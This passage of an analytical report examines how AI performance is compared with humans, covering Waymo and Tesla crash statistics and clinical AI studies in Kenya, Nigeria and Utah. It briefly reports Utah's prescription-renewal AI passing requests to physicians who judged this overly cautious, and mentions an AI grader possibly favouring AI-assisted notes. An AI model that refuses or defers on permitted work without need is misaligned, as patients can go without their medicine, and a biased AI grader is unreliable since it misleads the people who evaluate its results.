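But claims capture only some crashes. The earlier version of the study counted only claims that had ended or would probably end in a payment, a measure Kusano and colleagues describe as a proxy for responsibility. Jang's pricing paper uses 648 federally reported Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, or about 5.6 per million. The 11 claims come to 0.43 per million, so the reported crash rate is roughly 13 times the claim rate. The two figures cover different periods, but most of the gap comes from crashes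 that were too minor to lead to a claim or were someone else's fault.

Leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault makes sense if we want to know how often Waymo's software is to blame, but it can also hide crashes that a smoother driver would have avoided. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no good reason and the car behind runs into it, the driver behind will often have to pay, and the crash may never lead to a claim against Waymo.

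## Whether the miles match and who gets credit under supervision

A crash rate depends on which miles are counted as well as which crashes. A mile on a wide suburban road at noon is less dangerous than a mile through a city centre at 2 a.m. Lin and colleagues point out that dividing by mileage alone doesn't make a comparison valid, because the two sides may have driven in different places and conditions.

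Suppose people and an AI use the same two roads and are equally safe on each.

| | Crashes per million miles, human or AI | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes | AI miles (millions) | AI crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Busy road | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| Both roads | | 10 | 30 | 10 | 14 |

Overall, the AI has 1.4 crashes per million miles and people have 3.0, so the AI looks 53% safer even though it is no safer on either road. If it had driven nine of its ten million miles on the busy road instead, it would have had 46 crashes and looked 53% more dangerous.

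The remedy is to ask what the human rate would have been if people had split their miles the way the AI did:

> matched human rate = sum over all roads of (AI's share of miles on that road × human crash rate on that road)

Here that gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, the same as the AI's rate.

### Matching Waymo's streets and hours

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, applied this formula to Waymo, their employer. They used map cells of about 1.3 square kilometres instead of roads. They included only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, calculated the human crash rate in each cell, and weighted each cell by how many of Waymo's first 21.9 million driverless miles were driven there. The table shows how much this multiplied the human benchmark.

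| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the multipliers are above one because Waymo's customers want to go to busy places, so comparing Waymo with a citywide average would usually make it look less safe than it is. But Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a district where people crash less than in the rest of the city, and the multiplier was below one. Any company that launches in a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than average will look safer than it is against a citywide benchmark until it expands.

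Waymo now uses this method for its headline figures, and anyone can download the mileage for each cell and repeat the calculation. The results depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo had more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56), yet it reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and only 71% in Phoenix, because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%.

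The headline figures still don't account for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Chen and colleagues found a 2016 San Francisco dataset that divides traffic by time of day. Waymo did 40% of its driving there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for people. In those hours, human drivers had 25% more police-reported crashes per mile than average. Matching the human benchmark to Waymo's hours raised it by 5% to 16% for every outcome except deaths, where it fell by a statistically insignificant 2%.

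In a later Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used newer traffic data to match the hour, day of the week and location together. They covered 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and found that people who drove where and when Waymo does would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver in the same counties, depending on the outcome. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Without any matching, the reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%. So ignoring place and time makes Waymo look worse, but it still looks safer than human drivers.

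Matching by hour compares Waymo with worse drivers as well as with harder conditions. Streets may be more dangerous for everyone at 2 a.m., partly because of drunk drivers in other cars, and a fair benchmark should include that danger. But the human drivers in the benchmark are also more likely to be drunk or tired at that hour.

### Weather and empty miles

Hancock complained in the essay calling for a "non-collision rate", which Scientific American also published, that human crash statistics include driving through pouring rain and up snowy slopes, while much of the self-driving data came from western states in good weather. Using local crash records removes most of this problem, since it rarely snows in Waymo's cities. But Chen and colleagues say Waymo's cars don't operate when rain, fog or blowing sand becomes too heavy. The human benchmark includes people who drive anyway, which favours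 Waymo. Nobody has the human mileage data to correct for this, but the effect is probably small because such weather is uncommon where Waymo operates.

The comparison also depends on whether it counts every mile or only those that take someone somewhere. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, roughly the share Hubbard reported for Waymo in California, it drives two miles for each mile it carries a passenger. Compared with people driving themselves, an 82% reduction per mile then becomes a 64% reduction per passenger-carrying mile. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so the correction would be smaller in a comparison with them.

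Waymo argues that it would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but this doesn't follow from its crash rates. If robotaxis replace human driving, they could cover more than five times the miles they replace before crashes increased. But if they replace bus rides or add trips that people wouldn't otherwise have taken, even one extra mile adds some risk.

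### Which human is the right comparison

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It argues that these are the people on the road now, so the comparison shows how robotaxis change the number of crashes. Researchers judged earlier technologies such as automatic braking in the same way. This comparison also has the best data, because states publish crashes and mileage for all drivers but not for sober ones.

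One objection is that matching the average driver is a low standard. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, wrote that an automated car with an average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He estimated the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, using a study that filmed more than 3,500 volunteers driving. The volunteers met this standard for about 18.7% of their driving, which accounted for only 12.3% of their crashes. The ratio of 12.3 to 18.7 is 0.66, so model driving had about a third fewer crashes per mile than the volunteers' driving overall.

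If the same ratio applies to injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction against the average driver becomes about 73% against the model driver. This is a rough estimate. Most crashes in the filmed study were minor, and nearly all the improvement came from paying attention. Being sober made almost no difference, perhaps because people seldom drive drunk when they know they are being filmed. Sobriety would matter much more for fatal crashes, so comparing Waymo with sober drivers could reduce its advantage more for those crashes.

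Goodall also found that people with a child in the back seat crashed only a third as often as the average driver. Waymo would still have about 46% fewer injury crashes than these drivers. But parents may also drive at safer times and on safer roads, so their miles might not match Waymo's either.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the company's software avoided collisions in simulation better than a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard. No real driver fits that description, so there is no recorded crash rate per mile for comparison. The result shows how well the software responds to conflicts that Waymo chose to simulate, which is only part of how safely it drives.

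Robotaxis could be compared with professional drivers, since a passenger might otherwise have taken an Uber, but the crash data for those drivers may be unreliable. One estimate for human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco is a crash every 15,414 miles, or the 64.9 per million miles in the earlier table of benchmarks. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) warns that this estimate combines two datasets and may count some crashes twice, which would make human drivers look worse and robotaxis better.

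A human in a new car is a better comparison for separating the software's effect from the vehicle's. Modern cars can brake automatically, and a robotaxi shouldn't get credit for safety features that people could buy in a car they drive themselves. In the insurance study described earlier, comparing Waymo with newer cars made little difference, lowering its reduction in property-damage claims from 88% to 86%.

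*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by the Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, treats today's drivers as the main benchmark but accepts that society can expect more of a machine. That seems right. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the average driver, or better still with the drivers they replace, if anyone could measure that. Late at night, some of those drivers would have been the passengers themselves, driving after drinking. An engineer deciding whether the software is good enough should ask for at least the record of a sober, attentive person. For Waymo, the choice of benchmark changes the size of the safety advantage but not whether there is one, at least for injury crashes. The choice matters much more when the advantage is small.

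### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. That would make driving with FSD eight times safer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada, which matches the FSD figure. Tesla executives have called FSD ten times safer than a human driver.

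In June 2026, after a Reuters investigation of these figures, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine them, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), describes four faults in Tesla's method:

- Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag opens but compares them with US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. Federal data on airbag crashes were available.
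- The benchmark covers all cars on US roads, which are much older on average than Teslas and have fewer safety features.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD steers badly and the driver takes over eight seconds before the crash, Tesla's count leaves it out.
- Tesla relies on its cars to transmit the data, so a crash that destroys the transmitter can go missing. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

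All four favour Tesla. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claims or requested the data behind them, and wanted answers by July 6. They also urged it to make companies disclose their mileage and the method behind any public safety claim. Koopman had already examined the fine print of Tesla's November 2025 report in *New Tesla FSD safety data* and concluded that none of its main claims "stand up to scrutiny".

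Similar figures have reached regulators in Europe. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials FSD could save 32,000 lives. That number came from US data and assumed that Teslas using FSD replaced every vehicle.

Tesla's best defence is the comparison in *Article 39*, the safety evidence it prepared for European approval. It compares Tesla's cars with FSD on against Tesla's cars with a person driving and the standard safety features active. This removes the problem of older vehicles, uses the same definition of a collision for both, and separates different types of road. FSD still has between 40% and 69% fewer major collisions. That is a substantial reduction, but far from eight or ten times safer. On local streets, the 40% reduction makes FSD 1.7 times safer.

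Another weakness of the comparison, which Tesla acknowledges, is that drivers choose when to turn FSD on and the company can't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day. If people switch it off when a road looks difficult, the difficult miles count as manual driving and FSD looks safer than it is. Tesla describes the results as associations, not proof of cause.

Tesla's engineers have driven 793,000 miles with FSD in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. By Tesla's own benchmark, the average US driver would have only 1.2 major collisions over that distance and about a 30% chance of having none.

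### Why the driver's share matters

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would credit FSD for crashes its drivers prevented, because a driver who takes over and prevents a crash lowers the crash rate that Tesla reports.

Tesla replies that supervision is part of the product. It says FSD's safety also comes from monitoring drivers' attention and teaching them the system's limits, and that judging FSD only by its manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". This is a fair answer if the claim is that people crash less when they drive with FSD than without it, which is what a buyer who plans to supervise the car needs to know. But the same figures can't show that FSD would be safe without supervision, as a robotaxi would need to be.

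The size of the error depends on how many crashes drivers prevent. If they prevent a share *c* of the crashes that FSD would otherwise have, then

> crash rate of FSD alone = reported crash rate / (1 − *c*)

The last column below shows how large a share drivers would have to prevent before FSD alone was no safer than the benchmark.

| Benchmark | FSD's reported rate as a share of the benchmark | Crashes drivers would have to prevent |
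|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, by Tesla's method | 12% | 88% |
| Manually driven Tesla, major city roads | 31% | 69% |
| Manually driven Tesla, smaller connecting roads | 50% | 50% |
| Manually driven Tesla, local streets | 60% | 40% |

On local streets, FSD alone would be more dangerous than a person in the same car if drivers prevented more than 40% of its crashes. We can't tell from the crash count whether they do. The formula is a simplification, because some crashes are another driver's fault and a clumsy takeover can cause one. But as long as drivers prevent more crashes than they cause, FSD's reported crash rate makes the software look safer than it is.

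Disengagement reports count takeovers but don't show what share of them prevented a crash, and aviation records have the same gap for pilots' interventions. Goodall notes that test drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. If one in a thousand had prevented a crash, the cars alone would have had about 44 extra crashes per million miles, twice the rate of the filmed volunteers. If one in ten thousand had, the figure would be about four. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) tried to fill this gap by simulating what would have happened without the takeover and adding the simulated collisions to the real ones.

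Trained test drivers may also behave differently from customers. They are paid to watch for mistakes, while an owner who has gone months without needing to intervene may stop paying attention. A good record in testing could therefore overstate how safe the same software will be in ordinary use.

### Help from outside the car

People can still help driverless cars remotely. Waymo says this remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme follows industry best practice. Waymo's crash rate includes the benefit of this help, so the rate could be a poor guide for a city if the company later had far fewer remote staff per car. The San Francisco power cut showed that requests for help can overwhelm the remote team.

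To show how much of its safety record is due to the software, Waymo would need to publish how often its cars ask for help and how often the answer affects safety. Most requests may be about routine confusion, in which case the help has little effect on crashes. Definitions also matter for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that a remote operator may be steering the car, in which case a human is arguably driving it.

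Drivers who see a robotaxi might also prevent crashes by leaving it extra room or letting it go first, which would improve its record. There seems to be little evidence on how common this is. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, but this could be because Waymos brake predictably or because people keep their distance. Some people do the opposite. Waymo's 2020 study describes a simulated collision in which another driver cut in front of the car and braked immediately, apparently to provoke it. If people are more careful around robotaxis mostly because the cars are unusual, this advantage could fade as robotaxis become common.

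A robotaxi can also cause a crash without touching anything, for example if it stops suddenly and a motorcyclist swerves into another car. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. The same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers, so it favours robotaxis only if they cause more of these crashes than people do.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

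Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. In 2016, RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death is about e^(−*rm*). We want enough miles that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death. Setting e^(−*rm*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

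> miles needed = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

According to the paper on scientific consensus by Scanlon and colleagues, the US rate for 2024 was higher, at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. That lowers the required distance to 250 million miles, which Waymo had passed by June 2026, with 271 million driverless miles. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and Slotkin counts two people killed in crashes that involved a Waymo. Each fatal crash increases the required distance, even if someone else caused it.

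| Fatal events so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.20 per 100 million (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

With two fatal events, Waymo would need about 525 million miles to show that its rate is below the national average. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in March, it would reach that total in the second half of 2027, provided its cars were in no more fatal crashes. Two events in 271 million miles are consistent with a true rate between about 0.13 and 2.3 per 100 million miles (a 90% confidence interval), so Waymo could be anywhere from nine times safer than the national average to almost twice as dangerous.

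This test also requires too many miles of Waymo, because the national rate counts deaths while the Waymo figure counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues recommend counting vehicles on both sides. If every fatal crash killed one person and involved two vehicles, the human benchmark would double to 2.40 and the required mileage would fall from 525 million to about 262 million, which Waymo has already driven. Many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle, so the real requirement is somewhere between those two mileages.

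It is also unclear how dangerous the streets Waymo uses are for human drivers. Chen and colleagues found that matching the human rate of fatal crashes to Waymo's locations changed it by between −7% and +16%, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

All of these calculations also assume that the risk stayed the same. Jang objects that each software release changes the risk, so Waymo's mid-2023 system is not the same driver as its mid-2024 system. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few to measure anything. Both are right, because the pooled record is the best estimate available and an update could still introduce a deadly fault that would not show up in hundreds of millions of earlier miles.

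Passing the test would show only that Waymo is no deadlier than people. Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the national one, it would need about 4.5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that its rate was lower. But if deaths fell by 82%, as injury crashes have, a new fleet would have about a 79% chance of showing that it was safer within 395 million miles.

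Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with FSD, enough to estimate a death rate fairly well. At the national average, 4.4 billion miles would include about 53 deaths. But that estimate would describe FSD with a human ready to take over. It would also need a count of deaths from a source other than the cars' own transmissions, which can fail in fatal crashes.

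## Comparisons of clinical AI with doctors

Unlike a car crash, which leaves damage for somebody to find, a missed diagnosis may leave no trace until the patient gets worse, and by then the patient may be seeing a different doctor. The federal review of Medicare patients found that even harm that happens inside a hospital goes unrecorded about half the time.

Good decisions leave even less of a record. If a pharmacist notices that a dose is ten times too high and phones the doctor, the patient's record may show only the corrected dose. A doctor who suspects a blood clot, examines the leg and decides there isn't one may write nothing at all. Hospital files therefore can't provide a reliable human error rate, or show how often people catch each other's mistakes. Researchers have to estimate the error rate themselves, usually by asking other doctors to judge a sample of cases. The estimate depends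 on who judges the cases and what information they have.

### Why AI devices have so few reports

Manufacturers of medical devices in the US must tell the Food and Drug Administration when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could do so if repeated. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined these reports for about 950 devices that use AI. Most of the reports were about two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

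This is probably because the other devices' errors rarely get reported, though the devices could also be very safe. Suppose an AI that reads scans overlooks a tumour. If the radiologist spots it, nobody is harmed and there seems to be nothing to report. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may not find out for a year, and may then record the mistake as the radiologist's. The software hasn't broken down in either case, so it may not occur to anyone that it malfunctioned.

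Underreporting makes an AI device look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the bias in driving. The FDA's database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, and it has no comparable list of errors by doctors working without AI.

### Giving AI and doctors the same cases

Researchers can avoid these gaps by giving an AI and doctors the same cases and grading their answers the same way. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did this in a 2026 study in *Science*. They gave an OpenAI model and two physicians the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Other physicians then graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI.

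At triage, when the record contained the least information, the AI's diagnosis was right or very close in 67% of cases (51), against 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over the better physician runs from −4 to 27 percentage points. Pairing the answers case by case would probably narrow this interval, but two physicians would still be a very small sample of the profession.

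The hospital later admitted these patients, so the test leaves out people whom the emergency department sent home. Those patients matter for safety because a doctor can do harm by sending home someone who is seriously ill, or by ordering many tests for someone who isn't. The physicians in the study also worked only from the written record, whereas at the bedside they could have seen how pale the patient was or asked another question. Working from text did not put the AI at a disadvantage, so the restriction probably favours it in a comparison with doctors in their normal jobs. The study is good evidence that the AI could make better use of a triage note than these two physicians.

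Good care also requires more than a correct diagnosis. In *First, Do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the advice that 31 AI models give doctors, using 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Specialists rated how much harm or good each of 4,249 possible actions would do. The worst model gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22% of cases. The best models scored about 10 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians.

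About 77% of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Wu and colleagues included a "do nothing" baseline, an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. It can't prescribe the wrong drug, but it fails every patient who needs treatment. This adviser would look very safe in most incident records, because people report a drug that caused a reaction far more readily than a test nobody ordered. Doctors' omissions are underreported for the same reason, so a record that leaves out omissions favours whichever side does less.

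NOHARM used cases that a doctor had found difficult enough to send to a specialist, so its 22% figure does not measure the rate of dangerous advice in everyday use. A doctor had already examined each patient and decided which facts to include. No patient received the advice, so the harm is what specialists predicted it would cause.

### Two studies of the same tool in Kenya

Patients at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi mostly see clinical officers, who have about three years of training, rather than doctors. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the clinician types into the patient's record. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red light warns of a possible safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red light before continuing but can still overrule it.

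Two large studies of this tool seem to disagree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, who worked for Penda and OpenAI, reported the first in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The researchers report on 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, so the reported total may be a mistake. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

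A panel of 108 physicians judged only 5,666 of those visits, or about one in seven. They read the notes without knowing whether the clinician had used AI and scored each part of the visit from one to five, counting a one or two as an error. Korom and colleagues say that the tool avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. This was a 16% reduction, which implies that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits. The same calculation for treatment implies an error in more than half.

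Those rates are far higher than a clinic's own incident reports would show, because the panel looked for errors in a random sample instead of waiting for a complaint. To record the same events in both groups, Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have access and counted the red warnings they would have received. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer problems uncorrected than those without it. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and telling them how they ranked against their peers, and the gap widened.

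The study's weakness is that the panel saw the notes but not the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and Penda set it to give a red warning if vital signs were missing. Suppose two clinicians each ask a child's mother about vomiting, but only the one with AI records the answer. The panel would mark the other clinician down, though both children received the same care. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, the part of a visit that depends most on what the clinician writes down, where errors fell by 32%. Better notes are useful, but they could account for some of the reduction in recorded errors.

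Patients' reports gave weaker support. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model grade the notes, and its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. The larger figure may reflect a bias in AI graders toward notes that another AI helped write.

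### What the randomised trial found

The second study measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and an expert panel decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

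| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures, but after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The results probably differ because the groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw percentages would partly reflect differences between clinics, just as raw crash rates can partly reflect differences between roads. Still, the adjusted result could be due to chance, so the trial didn't show that AI reduced treatment failure.

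The trial did repeat the first study's finding about notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often in the AI group. However, patient outcomes did not clearly differ between the groups.

### How both results can be true

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, because many common conditions clear up by themselves. Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A clinician who gives an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold has made an error, but the patient will almost certainly recover within 14 days. Clinicians can therefore make treatment errors in more than half of visits while only 2% of treatments fail.

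The trial was also too small to detect the improvement expected from the first study. If the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors had carried over in full to treatment failures, the AI group would have had about 15 fewer failures than the 94 in the other group. With counts this size, chance alone could easily shift the difference by 26 in either direction. A trial would need roughly 55,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting such a reduction, and more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. For deaths and hospital stays, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

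Some features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. It began four days after the first study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. In the first study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning in the AI group fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. Clinicians in the trial also ignored much of the tool's advice. Reviewers considered 92% of the advice in 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases.

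The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI group but only 29 in the control group, which could have hidden harm. If a fifth of the missing patients had a treatment failure, the AI group would have 12 more failures and the control group 6 more. That wouldn't change the conclusion, but even a few missing patients can matter when only about 2% have the outcome.

AI may instead have improved the notes much more than the care. Some of the trial's more specific measures suggest this. Clinicians in the AI group were no better at using antibiotics correctly for fever or at diagnosing high blood pressure, though the numbers were small for some of these measures. The two Penda studies can't show how much of the improvement was real, because their reviewers never met the patients.

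### Asking a doctor who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to address this problem. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

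The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points fewer to 2 points more. With the AI, fewer plans left out a medicine the patient needed, but health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

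Three academic physicians also read the notes for 59 of the patients and judged that the AI reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those patients judged the reduction to be 4 points, which could be due to chance. The sample is too small to be sure that the two groups really differed, and the researchers had picked cases with unusual ratings. But the pattern is what we would expect if AI improves how a plan reads more than how well it suits the patient.

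The physicians at the clinic could also have been wrong. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about the long-term risks. To get evidence that didn't depend on opinion, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for three common conditions. The table shows percentages of patients.

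| Condition | Had it | Tested without having it, no AI / with AI | Had it but not tested, no AI / with AI | Had it but not tested by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6 | 52.2 / 48.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2 | 7.1 / 10.7 | 3.7 / 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Anaemia | 10.9 | 8.2 / 13.4 | 10.0 / 9.8 | 10.0 |

With AI, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for the other two conditions, and they missed about as many cases as before. The physicians (last column) ordered no test for about nine in ten of the people with anaemia. A study that used their decisions as the benchmark would have counted those misses as correct and penalised an AI that caught the anaemia.

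The researchers also checked whether the health workers filtered out the AI's bad advice. The workers followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. A hospital that relies on a human to catch an AI's mistakes would need to test whether that human can recognize them.

### Reviewing every AI renewal in Utah

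In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, reviewers judged the work of people with and without AI by the same standard. In Utah, physicians have been reviewing only the AI's decisions. Since January 2026 the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, such as drugs for high blood pressure. The AI checks for side effects and drug interactions, then either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new prescription or renew a controlled drug.

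In the first phase of Utah's program, a physician must approve each of the AI's renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review, sometimes for a colleague's patients. Most states also let pharmacists extend a prescription without asking the prescriber in some circumstances. The office acknowledges that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. Utah can therefore report how often physicians question the AI's decisions, but it has no comparable figure for physicians' own decisions.

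Before the pilot, Doctronic had advertised a much better figure, claiming that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure came from a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI agreed with the clinician's diagnosis only about four times in five (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate*, 2026). Urgent care mostly treats new problems, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

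Utah's data sheet covers the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28%, the AI passed the request to a physician, who considered this overly cautious 31% of the time. Multiplying these percentages gives each group's share of all requests.

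| AI's decision | Physician's view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6% |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19% |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 9% |

The first reviewer therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases, and most disagreements were about the AI being too cautious. The state welcomes such caution in a new system, but unnecessary caution can harm patients if they run out of medicine while waiting.

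Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved about six of the other nine. No second physician checked the 91, and one might have questioned some of them. If both physicians had to approve, the figure couldn't be above 91% and would probably be lower.

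*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the state medical board, says that physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, many disagreements with the AI reflect differences between physicians more than mistakes by the AI. But the second reviews that Fierce Healthcare describes cover only disputed cases, so they can't show how often two physicians would agree on an ordinary case.

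The physicians who review the renewals also work for Doctronic, and they judge whether a renewal is appropriate from information the AI has gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician may not know about it. Agreement could also be high because the reviewers aren't looking closely. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, warns that review under time pressure can become a formality, and wants medical boards to require a record of every time a clinician overrides an AI. Such a record would include the AI errors that clinicians catch, which usually go uncounted when an AI is supervised. The state has started an independent review of the pilot.

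Reviewing every AI decision makes the AI look worse next to ordinary renewals, whose mistakes mostly go unnoticed. But relying on the company's own physicians and the AI's own questions makes the AI look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The state could find out by having independent physicians review a mix of AI and ordinary renewals without telling them which are which.

### The medical board's objection

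The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the pilot only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the dose is still right. Otherwise, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable drugs for months or years.

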